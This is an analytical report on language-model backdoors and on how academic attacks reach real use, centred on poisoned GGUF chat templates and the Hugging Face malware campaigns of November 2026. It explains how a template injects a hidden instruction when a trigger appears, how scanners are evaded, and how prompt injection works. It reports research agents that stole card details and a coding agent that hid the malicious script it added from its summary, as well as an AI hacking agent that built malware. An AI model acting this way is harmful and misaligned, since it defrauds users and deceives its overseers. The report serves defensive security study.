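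Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. After Syros and colleagues planted their backdoors, they trained the models again to restore ordinary coding ability. The attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. They ran this training in the role of the attacker, so it is a weaker test than a customer's own retraining would be. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns defenders not to assume that training on clean data will remove a backdoor.

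But backdoors don't always survive changes to a model. Tanveer took four models in which the attack had produced the full payload and rounded their weights, which is similar to what people do when they compress a model. None of the four then produced the full payload. An attacker who expected compression might be able to design a backdoor that survives it. A hub that finds a backdoored model should therefore test the models derived from it rather than assume that they are all infected or all safe.

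Code written by a backdoored agent can also remain in use after the agent is withdrawn. In a scenario by Banerjee, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence backdoors a leading coding model so that it writes subtly flawed code for American projects. The developer finds out nine months later. Since nobody can tell the good code from the bad, companies and agencies have to rewrite years of software.

Banerjee himself doubts parts of this scenario. A trigger as common as American code would probably activate the backdoor during testing, before the model's release. An obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but the backdoor would affect only projects that contain it. Spies could plant the phrase in projects they had already broken into, but that attack would be narrower than the one in the scenario. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) also says defenders have some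 structural advantages against models that secretly serve one party, such as being able to check one company's model against another's.

He also observes that, in state sabotage generally, the public never hears about the most successful operations. That is probably true, but the public would also hear nothing if nobody had tried, so a company can't use this observation to decide how much to spend.

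Because backdoors can persist, it is worth knowing which models an organisation runs and where they came from. A software bill of materials lists every component of a product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says such a list lets an organisation find out within hours rather than weeks where it is exposed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep one. Since September 2026 it has also required them to report, within 24 hours, vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A similar list of models and their parent versions would be useful however an attacker had planted the backdoor.

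Defenders can also limit the damage before they know that a model is compromised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hidden compromise as hard to rule out but "straightforward to constrain" at well-designed system boundaries, and says this is "often omitted from alarmist accounts". Defenders can restrict what the agent can change and where it can send data, and keep logs that it cannot alter.

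## How often academic attacks have reached real use

One argument for preparing early is that criminals and spies have used attacks years after researchers published them and people in industry called them impractical. If this happens often, security teams could use published backdoors to predict the attacks they will face. But some famous attacks seem never to have been used, and in several cases where an attack did reach real use, the attackers may never have read the research.

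### Ransomware

In 1989 a program called the AIDS Information Trojan scrambled the names of its victims' files and demanded money to restore them. The extortion failed because the program contained the key to undo the scrambling, and anyone who took the program apart could find it.

Adam Young and Moti Yung described a solution to this problem in a 1996 paper. It used public-key cryptography, in which a public key encrypts data and a different, private key decrypts it. The malware carries only the attacker's public key. It encrypts the victim's files with a random key, encrypts that random key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copy. Only the attacker, who holds the private key, can recover the random key, and a key that one victim buys back won't decrypt anyone else's files.

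Young and Yung (2017) recall in *Cryptovirology* that some listeners thought no victim would ever pay. An expert on computer viruses reviewed their 2004 book and found it of "little practical use". By 2017 ransomware was earning criminals an estimated $1 billion a year.

Adoption was slow. By mid-2006, ten years after the paper, criminals were using public-key encryption in an extortion program called Gpcode. The method still did not become dominant, and Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", a different kind of ransomware. The big change came in 2013 with CryptoLocker, which took payment in bitcoin. According to Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*, criminals had lacked a way to communicate that was hard to monitor and a way to get paid outside financial regulation. Young and Yung had assumed that attackers would demand electronic money,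 which did not yet exist in a useful form.

Young and Yung say that today's criminals use exactly the business model they described. Their prediction was very good, but that doesn't show that any criminal learned the method from them. Public-key cryptography was already in textbooks, and the 1989 AIDS Trojan had given people the idea of holding files to ransom.

A company that bought a specialised defence in 1996 would have waited at least a decade for it to be useful. But Young and Yung mainly recommended keeping good backups, which made sense even for companies that dismissed their attack, because backups also protect against fires, broken disks and employee mistakes.

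### MD5 and the Flame malware

MD5 is a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 128-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures often cover only the fingerprint, so a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same fingerprint. In 2004 Wang and colleagues showed how to produce two files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision. But the two files could differ only in a random-looking stretch, which made it hard to do much damage with them.

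Later researchers removed this limit with what they called a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks any two beginnings of equal length, P and P′, and computes short blocks C and C′ so that for every ending S,

MD5(P ‖ C ‖ S) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S),

where ‖ means that one piece follows the other. P can be part of a harmless certificate and P′ part of a dangerous one. In 2009 researchers presented a forged certificate that would have let them vouch for any website.

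In May 2012 investigators found Flame, espionage malware that had mostly infected computers in Iran. It could spread to other Windows machines by posing as a Microsoft update. Its makers had got a Microsoft licensing service to sign an innocent-looking certificate with the same fingerprint as the one they wanted. Experts who analysed Flame were nearly certain that a government had developed it.

That was eight years after the first collisions. But Flame had been active since at least 2010, so the gap was really six years at most, and its victims were unaware of it for about two years or more. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, suggest that Flame's makers avoided discovery partly by choosing each target carefully. This is probably the most uncomfortable part of the story for backdoors, because an attack can begin long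 before the public learns of it.

Flame's makers drew on academic work but did not copy the published chosen-prefix attack. Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI who had helped develop that attack, at first assumed that they had copied it, but CWI (2012) announced that Flame used an unknown variant. According to the reconstruction by Fillinger and Stevens, Flame's method built on the differences between messages that Wang and colleagues had used in 2004, but its makers had worked out their own way of getting to a chosen-prefix collision.

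Flame's makers also used a less efficient method than the published attack. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that one collision took about 2^49.3 runs of MD5's basic step, or some 40,000 hours on a single processor core. That is about 27 times as much work as the published attack, which needs 2^44.55 runs. Free software for making these collisions had been available since mid-2009, so Flame's makers either already had their own method or preferred it for some other reason. Keeping the 2009 attack secret would probably not have stopped them.

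Flame also shows that mostly successful preparation can still fail. Microsoft knew that MD5 was weak and had been moving new signatures to better hash functions since at least 2008, but it overlooked the licensing service.

### Dependency confusion

Dependency confusion is the best example of attackers copying researchers. Many companies build software from packages, some of which they write themselves and keep on private servers. If an outsider publishes a package on a public site with the same name as one of these private packages, the company's installer may fetch the outsider's version instead.

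Alex Birsan used this trick to run harmless test code inside more than 35 companies, including Microsoft and Apple, and earned over $130,000 in rewards for reporting it. Sonatype (2021), a company that sells protection against malicious packages, covered his research on 9 February 2021. Within 48 hours it had flagged more than 275 imitations, mostly from people also hoping for rewards.

The first clearly malicious copies that Sonatype found date from about 2 March, 21 days after Birsan published his research. Sonatype's *Newly Identified Dependency Confusion Packages Target Amazon, Zillow, and Slack* describes packages that stole files of password hashes or users' command histories. Some also gave their author remote control of the machine. One contained an exact copy of a script from Birsan's own test packages, which is direct evidence that an attacker drew on the research.

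There is less evidence of harm. Sonatype had not detected any of its customers running the malicious packages, and it inferred their authors' intentions from the code and the lack of any notice that the packages were for research. The number of imitations is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. Sonatype's *Why are Dependency Confusion Attacks Not Going Away?* counts more than 10,000 within weeks, but some came from activists who wanted to publicise the problem. Real attackers did keep using the method, though, and the malicious PyTorch component of December 2022 relied on the same confusion of names.

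### Prompt injection and poisoned memory

The closest comparison for model backdoors is indirect prompt injection, which is prompt injection through web pages and files. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. They published their prompts and demonstrations online, so copying the attack needed almost no skill.

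In December 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported a web page that sold "military glasses" using a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad-review system approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, so criminals took at most about 34 months to start using indirect prompt injection. Someone may have used it earlier for another purpose. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an AI ad reviewer in real use.

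A clearer attempt to make money followed in 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler. One used a fake documentation page with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, with the payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested the malicious sites on an agent running 26 different models, and four of the models made the payment. These tests show that the fraud could work, but not that it had any victims. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

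Large surveys of the web make the problem look less serious. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. In about four-fifths of cases, the site's own operator had written the instructions, often to protect content or expose visiting bots, so many were not attacks in the usual sense. The most common template tells a model reading the page to return random numbers. In 5,200 trials across 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and around 1% or less when they were given the structure of the page.

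Google ran a similar search and mostly found pranks, experiments and attempts to get a business recommended. It did not see much use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using this research at scale. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google attributes the slow start to people thinking the attack exotic and difficult, and to hijacked AI systems often being unable to carry out a harmful action reliably. It expects more attacks because more capable agents are better targets. Both surveys looked for known phrases on public pages and would have missed unusual wording, private email and most social media.

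Greshake and colleagues also predicted that an injection could copy itself into an assistant's memory and persist into later conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were doing this for marketing. Over 60 days it found 50 prompts from 31 companies, one of which sold security products. The prompts were hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI, and they told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft says all the companies were real businesses, "not hackers or scammers".

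That is a gap of three years, if manipulative advertising counts as malicious use. It probably does under the definition of "in the wild" used here, since the users had not agreed to it. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that promised better visibility in AI answers. The marketers had a commercial reason to use these tools, and there is no sign that they had read any security research.

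### Model extraction and distillation

People sometimes cite the recent accusations against Chinese AI companies as another academic prediction that came true. The link is weak. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues showed how to steal a model by sending it queries. For a simple kind of model called logistic regression, which gives the probability p that an input x belongs to a class,

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b.

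Each answer gives the thief one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant b. If the input has d features, d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for w and b, which gives the thief an almost exact copy of the model.

Nobody can do that to a modern language model with billions of weights. The 2026 accusations concern distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. The new model acquires some of the old one's abilities without having the same weights or even the same design. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation to six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale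 Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which dates the start of the activity to late 2024 or earlier.

The gap is about eight years counting from Tramèr's paper, but these are still allegations, and the method has a different origin. Developers had been distilling their own models for years to make them smaller and cheaper, so a company that wanted to copy a rival's model didn't need an academic paper on theft. Both Anthropic and the agencies call distilling one's own models legitimate, and Fortune (2026), reporting Anthropic's accusation, raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The campaigns are supposed to be illicit because of the fake accounts and the broken terms of service.

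### Famous attacks that nobody seems to have used

In 2014 Kim and colleagues described a fault in memory chips, now called Rowhammer. A program that repeatedly reads the same row of a chip can change bits in neighbouring rows, which it should not be able to touch. The next year, researchers at Google used the fault to take control of a Linux computer. Twelve years after the first paper, there appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of malicious use.

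Researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two highly publicized flaws that together affected most of the world's computers, in January 2018. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, while Spectre could make other programs leak private data. Within weeks the testing firm AV-TEST had collected more than 100 related samples, but most looked like researchers' test code. A working Spectre exploit turned up on VirusTotal in 2021, apparently from a commercial kit that companies use to test their own security. Neither the samples nor the exploit was linked to a victim, and no confirmed attack seems to have followed.

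The lack of known attacks doesn't show that defenders wasted their effort. Operating system makers released fixes for Meltdown almost immediately, and browser makers made Spectre harder to use, so attackers may have stayed away partly because of these precautions. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. The discoverers wrote on their website that they did not know whether anyone had abused the flaws, and that an attack would leave no trace in traditional log files. Much the same could be true of a backdoored model.

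The wait for real use has been about as long for adversarial examples made with gradients. Szegedy and colleagues described them for modern neural networks in late 2013, and thousands of papers have followed, but no confirmed criminal use seems to be public. In the phishing study, the attackers blurred logos instead. Researchers were right that criminals want to fool classifiers but wrong, at least so far, about the method they would use.

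### Why the successes mislead

Here are all the cases side by side:

| Technique | First published | First confirmed malicious use | Gap | Did attackers draw on the research? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public-key extortion | 1996 | By mid-2006 | About 10 years | Not shown |
| MD5 collisions | 2004 | Discovered 2012, active by 2010 | 8 years to discovery | Partly |
| Dependency confusion | February 2021 | March 2021 | 21 days | Yes, one copied a script |
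| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | December 2025 or earlier | At most 34 months | Not shown |
| Poisoned AI memory | February 2023 | February 2026, by marketers | 3 years | Not shown |
| Model extraction | 2016 | Alleged distillation from late 2024 | About 8 years | Not shown, and the method differs |
| Gradient-based adversarial examples | 2013 | None known | 13 years so far | – |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | None known | 12 years so far | – |
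| Spectre and Meltdown | January 2018 | None known | Almost 9 years so far | – |

Six of the nine rows show some sort of real use, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of academic attacks reach criminals. These cases are on the list because they are famous, and real use is one of the easiest ways for an academic attack to become famous.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 attacks and criminals eventually use 50 of them. People remember 40 of the 50 attacks that criminals used (80%) but only 19 of the other 950 (2%). A list made from memory would then contain 59 attacks, of which 40 (68%) had reached real use, compared with 5% of all published attacks.

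Young and Yung write in *Cryptovirology* that extortion was only one of many attacks they had worked out, and that most of the others would probably be overlooked until someone publicised a large real-world case. Most people who cite their 1996 prediction do not mention the other attacks. Young and Yung would reply that most of those attacks are designed to be covert, so nobody knows how many have happened. The list of cases therefore has errors in both directions, because people forget attacks that came to nothing and never hear about some that worked.

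A better estimate would track every published attack to see whether it reached real use. Nobody seems to have done this for academic attacks, but people do it for software vulnerabilities. The best-known effort, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues, who described its third version in 2023, had records of exploitation attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%.

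The American government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities gives a much lower figure, about 0.5%. At the end of 2025, it listed just under 1,500 of the roughly 300,000 published vulnerabilities. The figures differ because the scoring system counts attempts that network sensors pick up, including failed ones, while the catalog requires reliable evidence of exploitation and a fix or workaround that users can apply.

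Either way, attackers are known to have used only a small minority of published flaws, so publication alone is a weak reason for a security team to spend money defending against an attack. But for several reasons, neither 6.4% nor 0.5% sensibly estimates the chance that attackers will adopt a particular kind of model backdoor.

The vulnerability figures are too low as a guide to how often backdoor techniques reach real use. A vulnerability in these databases is usually one mistake in one product, often an obscure one, while a backdoor technique is more like a whole class of mistakes. Poisoning a training set can work on thousands of different models, and the technique would count as having reached real use if attackers used it on just one of them.

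Attacks on software flaws and attacks through model backdoors differ even more in how they can be detected. Security companies can write a signature for a known software flaw and count attempts to exploit it. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary word, and nobody operates sensors that would recognise it, so the observed rate of attacks on models could stay at zero for some time after the attacks had started.

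By contrast, differences in access mean the vulnerability figures may be too high for some backdoor techniques, such as those that need access to a developer's training data. An attacker can often try a software exploit on every machine on the internet in an afternoon, because the flaw is already there. With a backdoor, the attacker has to create the flaw and then get someone to use the model. There is no good way to combine these corrections, so probably nobody has a usable base rate for model backdoors.

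### What separated the two groups

The skill and computing power a technique requires seem to determine which attackers can use it more than whether anyone will. Flame's makers went ahead even though they needed expert cryptographers and, by Fillinger and Stevens's estimate, about 560 processor cores for each three-day attempt. By contrast, anyone can download a program that tests a computer for Rowhammer.

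How easily an attack can be copied mainly affects how soon others use it. Birsan's imitators needed only a free account and a plausible package name, and they started within days. The marketers only had to install a plugin. Altered chat templates would be similarly easy to copy. But an easy attack can still go unused, as Spectre did despite its public test code, and criminals made little use of published prompt injections for almost three years.

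Attackers had little to gain from hijacking a chatbot in 2023. It could mislead its user or perhaps leak a conversation, while a hijacked agent in 2026 may be able to spend money. Ransomware was also unattractive until criminals had a safe way to collect payment. Both techniques hardly changed, but they became attractive because of outside developments that a security team would miss if it followed only the research papers.

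Payoff alone can't explain which academic attacks reach real use. Spectre and Meltdown could expose passwords and encryption keys, which criminals want, but criminals can get passwords more easily with a fake login page. Similarly, attackers don't need gradient calculations when blurring a logo gets it past the filter. Flame's makers had a stronger reason to use a difficult attack. A forged Microsoft signature let them install software on Windows computers without relying on a mistake by the owners, and it's difficult to think of an easier way to do that.

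Whether attackers had an easier route probably separates the two groups best, but this explanation was fitted to nine cases after the fact, and nobody has tested it on new ones. It suggests that attackers are less likely to use backdoors in AI agents for now. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that prompt injection requires less skill and money than a backdoor, and almost no control over the model. Poisoning an agent's memory now also gives attackers some of a backdoor's persistence. An attacker who only wants an agent to recommend a product or make a payment has little reason to alter its weights while injections still work.

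## Poisoned chat templates: from published research to real attacks

In July 2025, researchers publicly demonstrated a backdoor stored in a model's chat template. On 27 November 2026, Düzgün reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that someone had rewritten the templates of five models on Hugging Face to get malware onto people's computers. This is the clearest case so far of a language-model backdoor technique moving from research into real attacks.

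### What a chat template does

A language model reads one continuous stretch of text. Before each reply, the software running the model uses a program called a chat template to turn the conversation into that text, with markers that separate the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions, usually from whoever built the product, and the user normally doesn't see it. Each family of models needs its own markers, so developers supply a template with the model.

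Because the template is a program, it can contain conditions. Legitimate templates use them for things like formatting a list of tools. An attacker can add a condition that checks the user's latest message for a trigger and, if the trigger is there, puts a hidden instruction ahead of everything else. Write m for the conversation and T(m) for the text that the original template produces. With a trigger t and a hidden instruction p, the altered template T′ produces

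- p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains t;
- T(m), otherwise.

The weights are the same in both cases. The model behaves differently because it receives different text and because its developers trained it to prioritize instructions in the system prompt.

The second condition makes this kind of backdoor very hard to find by testing. The road-sign network lost some accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, but a model with an altered template receives exactly the same text as before whenever the trigger is absent, so no test without the trigger can show a difference. Reading the template can reveal the change, because the template is plain text that anyone can inspect before running the model.

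Most people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the template into one file. Developers typically release full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed GGUF versions that people download. In April 2026, about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories (a repository is the page and files for one model) contained GGUF files. A stranger can therefore distribute an altered template by uploading a GGUF file, as volunteers routinely do.

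### What the researchers showed

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the attack in July 2025 under the name "Poisoned GGUF Templates" and warned that an attacker could also make a repository display a clean template online.

The companies best placed to act already knew about poisoned chat templates. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that their team, which included Pillar staff, reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face decided that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system and required no immediate changes. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

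Fogel and colleagues measured how well the attack works in a paper that first circulated in February 2026. They tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four conditions, with and without the altered template and with and without the trigger.

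Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template and the trigger were both present. In the other conditions, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. That change probably came from adding the trigger phrase to the question, since the altered template does nothing without the trigger. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, such as a date three years off.

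In a second experiment, the models were instructed to include a link chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, they included a visible link 90% of the time, a link hidden in the formatting 81% of the time and an encoded link 67% of the time. No model included the link without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results in four programs for running models, as expected, since all four apply whatever template is in the file.

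Models that are better at following instructions seem easier to attack this way. The largest Llama model answered 97.2% of questions correctly in normal use and 0.2% when triggered, while the smallest fell from 71.8% to 19.2%. There were exceptions, such as a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that still answered 67.6% correctly when triggered, down from 90.0%.

Fogel and colleagues then tried the attack on agents. They gave a shopping agent an altered template with a trigger that appears naturally on a checkout page. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. They also tested a coding agent five times with the trigger. It added a script to a web page that sent visitors' login data to the researchers, and it left the script out of its summary of the work.

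These demonstrations were very small, but the team also ran 3,868 episodes on two standard sets of agent tasks. On one set, AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 69% for one model, 61% for another and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, it stayed below 1%. Defences against prompt injection barely helped, because they filter what an agent reads from web pages and tools, but the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On the other set, one defence cut the attack's success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its normal tasks.

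Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) published similar results the same month in *BadTemplate*. They used altered templates to make models misclassify sentences containing a trigger word or phrase, with success rates of up to 100%. They tested six open models and three closed ones. The results for closed models matter less in practice, because the company that runs a closed model also controls its template, but they show that those models would follow the instruction in an altered template if it reached them.

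Both teams found that Hugging Face's scanners did not flag their altered templates. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether templates were malicious, and it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

### Looking for real cases before November

Several people searched for poisoned templates in the wild. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, collected the templates from about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. He removed duplicates and read the roughly 50 that remained, and none looked malicious. He called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited" and recommended repeating the search routinely. In January, a sceptic could fairly have cited this result as evidence that security teams should spend their money elsewhere.

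By June, *Canary* had scanned 185,000 models in a wider audit and flagged 24 templates as dangerous. Twenty of them tried to run code on the computer that loaded the model, which is ordinary malware delivered through a chat template. The other four changed the model's output. The clearest example inserted a link and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions, but it was in a repository that its owner had labelled a test.

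Probably not all four of these were real attacks. Fogel and colleagues had uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them, and other researchers may have done the same. A suspicious template shows that someone built a backdoor, but not that they meant to use it on strangers.

### The November campaigns

Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 were GGUF repositories. Düzgün's software analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious models from two accounts, or about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories.

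All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the original model's tendency to refuse certain requests. This is a sensible lure because the original developer rarely offers such a version, so people have to get it from a third party. Attackers can also hide a malicious model among many similar ones. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such tags in July.

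The trojan campaign consisted of two models, uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Its author appended a Windows trojan to each model file, after the weights. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts listed in the file's index, so they ignored the trojan and the models worked normally. In one file, the author compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

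The templates were clean at first, but the attacker replaced them on 26 November, up to four days after the uploads, and again about nine hours later. The new templates contained instructions for the model to start every answer with a command that would extract the trojan from the file and run it. If the user copied and ran that command, the trojan gave the attacker remote control of the computer and the passwords saved in the browser, and mined cryptocurrency when the machine was idle.

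Because of this delay, a hub that checks templates only when a model is first uploaded would have found nothing wrong with these two. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the same account had created 12 empty repositories named after models not yet released. The attacker presumably planned to fill them once people started searching for those names.

The agent campaign targeted software instead of people. Its author uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November and advertised them to security specialists. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction that any agent able to run commands should download a script and run it in a hidden window. Nobody recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown, but it was stored on a hacked website, so the campaign is unlikely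 to have been an innocent experiment.

There are good reasons to doubt that the agent campaign worked well. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and few people would trust a model that small to run a coding agent. Fogel and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were the least likely in their tests to follow hidden instructions, although they did not test this one. Still, an attacker who pays nothing for each download can accept a low success rate.

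Both campaigns used the published method of hiding instructions in a template, but only the agent campaign used a backdoor as defined here, with a trigger that makes it hard to notice. The trojan campaign, which had the larger share of downloads, used no trigger. Its templates changed every reply, so a user would see the odd command at once.

### How many victims, and who has checked

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The trojan campaign accounted for 1,946 of them, or 80%. Düzgün gives the total as "2400+ Victims" in the headline, but contradicts this in the report by pointing out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

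Even the number of people who downloaded the models would overstate the harm. Anyone who downloaded a model from the trojan campaign before 26 November got the trojan but not the template that contained instructions for starting it. Later downloaders still had to run the command themselves, and the agent campaign worked only if the agent had permission to run commands. There is no public count of infected computers, and it may be that no computers were infected.

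Hugging Face disabled all five models for breaching its content policy, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. By 28 November the download count had reached 2,807. The extra 379 downloads are the most likely to have included the finished templates. Dobler (2026) also reported the removal, in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*.

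The best independent check is *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. It confirmed on 29 November that all five repositories were disabled. It also found that a copy from the agent campaign was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, with 173 downloads. The copy's digital fingerprint matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file.

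That confirms where the files were and what happened to them, but not what the trojan does. KIberblick did not download the model, and the other articles rely on Düzgün's analysis. Düzgün released a scanner for this kind of attack on the same day as the report, so the report also advertises the scanner. The account is detailed enough for others to check, and the removals are consistent with it, but an analysis of the trojan by a second laboratory would help.

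Five is also a minimum, because the scan covered one site on one day and would have missed anything attackers had already taken down. Fogel and colleagues point out that attackers can evade scanners that look for known patterns by disguising the condition in a template, for instance by encoding the trigger.

### Malicious uploads that needed no backdoor

Other attackers were using Hugging Face in the same months, and most of them ignored the model's behaviour altogether.

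The largest campaign of the autumn used fake copies of Qwen2, a small open model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises findings by the security firm Pluto Security. Starting in September, someone published 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, and people downloaded them more than 32,000 times. The most popular one contained no model. If the user allowed the repository's code to run, as some legitimate models require, it installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's scanners didn't catch it, and within days of the first removals the attacker published 19 more repositories.

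Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That is only about 16 cents per download, but the attacker had spent nothing on training a model or designing a trigger.

Another case came to light on 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the security firm JFrog traced a fake Llama model to an AI agent built for hacking. The model's files contained code to steal passwords and access keys from the servers that loaded it. The agent tested the code on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, and so published its own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 related repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims. The fake model also had a malicious template, but it tried to run code on the computer rather than change the model's answers.

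In May, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) had reported an even more popular fake. The fake copied the description of a real OpenAI release and came with a program that stole data from Windows computers.

| Upload (all 2026) | Downloads | What would do the harm | Was the model's behaviour changed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake OpenAI release, May | Over 200,000 | Bundled program that steals data | No |
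| Fake Qwen2 models, from September | Over 32,000 | Bundled code that mines cryptocurrency | No |
| Fake models from an AI agent, November | Not reported | Bundled code that steals passwords and keys | No |
| Trojan campaign, November | 1,946 | Trojan that the user starts | Yes, in every reply |
| Agent campaign, November | 482 | Script that an agent downloads and runs | Yes, after a trigger |

Downloads are a poor measure of infections in every row of the table. But the fake OpenAI release had more than 80 times as many downloads as the two template campaigns combined, and the fake Qwen2 models had about 13 times as many. Attackers seem to have gained more from convincingly copying something popular than from any clever technique inside the model.

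### Attackers adapted only as far as they needed to

The case supports preparing early. About 16 months passed between Pillar Security's publication and the November uploads, less than half the time criminals took to start using indirect prompt injection. The month before that publication, two companies that could have added checks declined to, and a careful search in January 2026 found nothing to worry about. A defender who dropped the subject because there were no attacks in January would have been wrong by the end of the year.

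The attackers also had a practical reason to use templates. Loading a GGUF file does not run code, so a trojan hidden inside one would not start on its own. They altered the template to get a person or an agent to start the trojan. If more programs refuse to run code bundled with models, attackers who now rely on that code may well turn to templates too.

It is less clear whether the attackers learned the method from researchers. Düzgün notes that the agent campaign follows the pattern that Fogel and colleagues had tested. Their team had also released a tool for replacing the template in a GGUF file. On 6 November, about two weeks before the first upload, a speaker explained the attack at a conference run by OWASP (2026), a software security organisation. The timing suggests that the attackers may have drawn on this work, but nobody has found copied code like the script that exposed one of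 Birsan's imitators. The attackers could also have worked out the method themselves, since anyone who opens a template can see that instructions can be added to it.

The details support sceptics at least as much. Researchers had shown backdoors that quietly corrupt answers, plant flaws in code or steal card numbers during a purchase, but the attackers used none of these. They chose a kind of attack that needs no training, expensive hardware or changes to the weights, and used it to deliver ordinary malware. Herley's economics would predict this, since attackers can make money from stolen passwords but usually not from subtly wrong answers.

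Waiting also seems to have done little harm in this case, and a company that had never heard of poisoned templates before 26 November was probably no worse off for it. Because templates are readable, one researcher could check every template on the hub, and found the malicious models within a week of the first upload. Hugging Face removed them within about two days of the discovery. The defence takes so little time to build that even a short warning leaves almost no gap in the earlier formula.

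Limits on what an agent may do would have helped against the agent campaign, as they do against prompt injection. Comparing a downloaded template with the original developer's takes little effort, but it produces false alarms because many people edit templates for good reasons. Hodgkinson compared the templates shown on repository pages with those inside the files and found that the differences were generally harmless.

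Template-level backdoors no longer belong in the research-only class, even though the evidence rests mainly on one analysis and there is no confirmed victim. MITRE's July label of Demonstrated predates the campaigns and now looks out of date. Weight-level backdoors stay in the research-only class. Attackers who could get what they wanted by editing a few lines of text had no reason to try anything harder, and Düzgün's scan could not have detected a weight-level backdoor if someone had used one. The scanner can rebuild an infected GGUF file without its hidden additions, but it leaves any backdoor in the weights intact.

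## Whether a real weight-level backdoor would be noticed

Düzgün's scan covered every public model repository on Hugging Face, but it could not have found a backdoor in the weights. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case or credible allegation of a real attacker using one. Sceptics can take this as a sign that attackers aren't interested, though people who favour early preparation can answer that nobody would have noticed such an attack.

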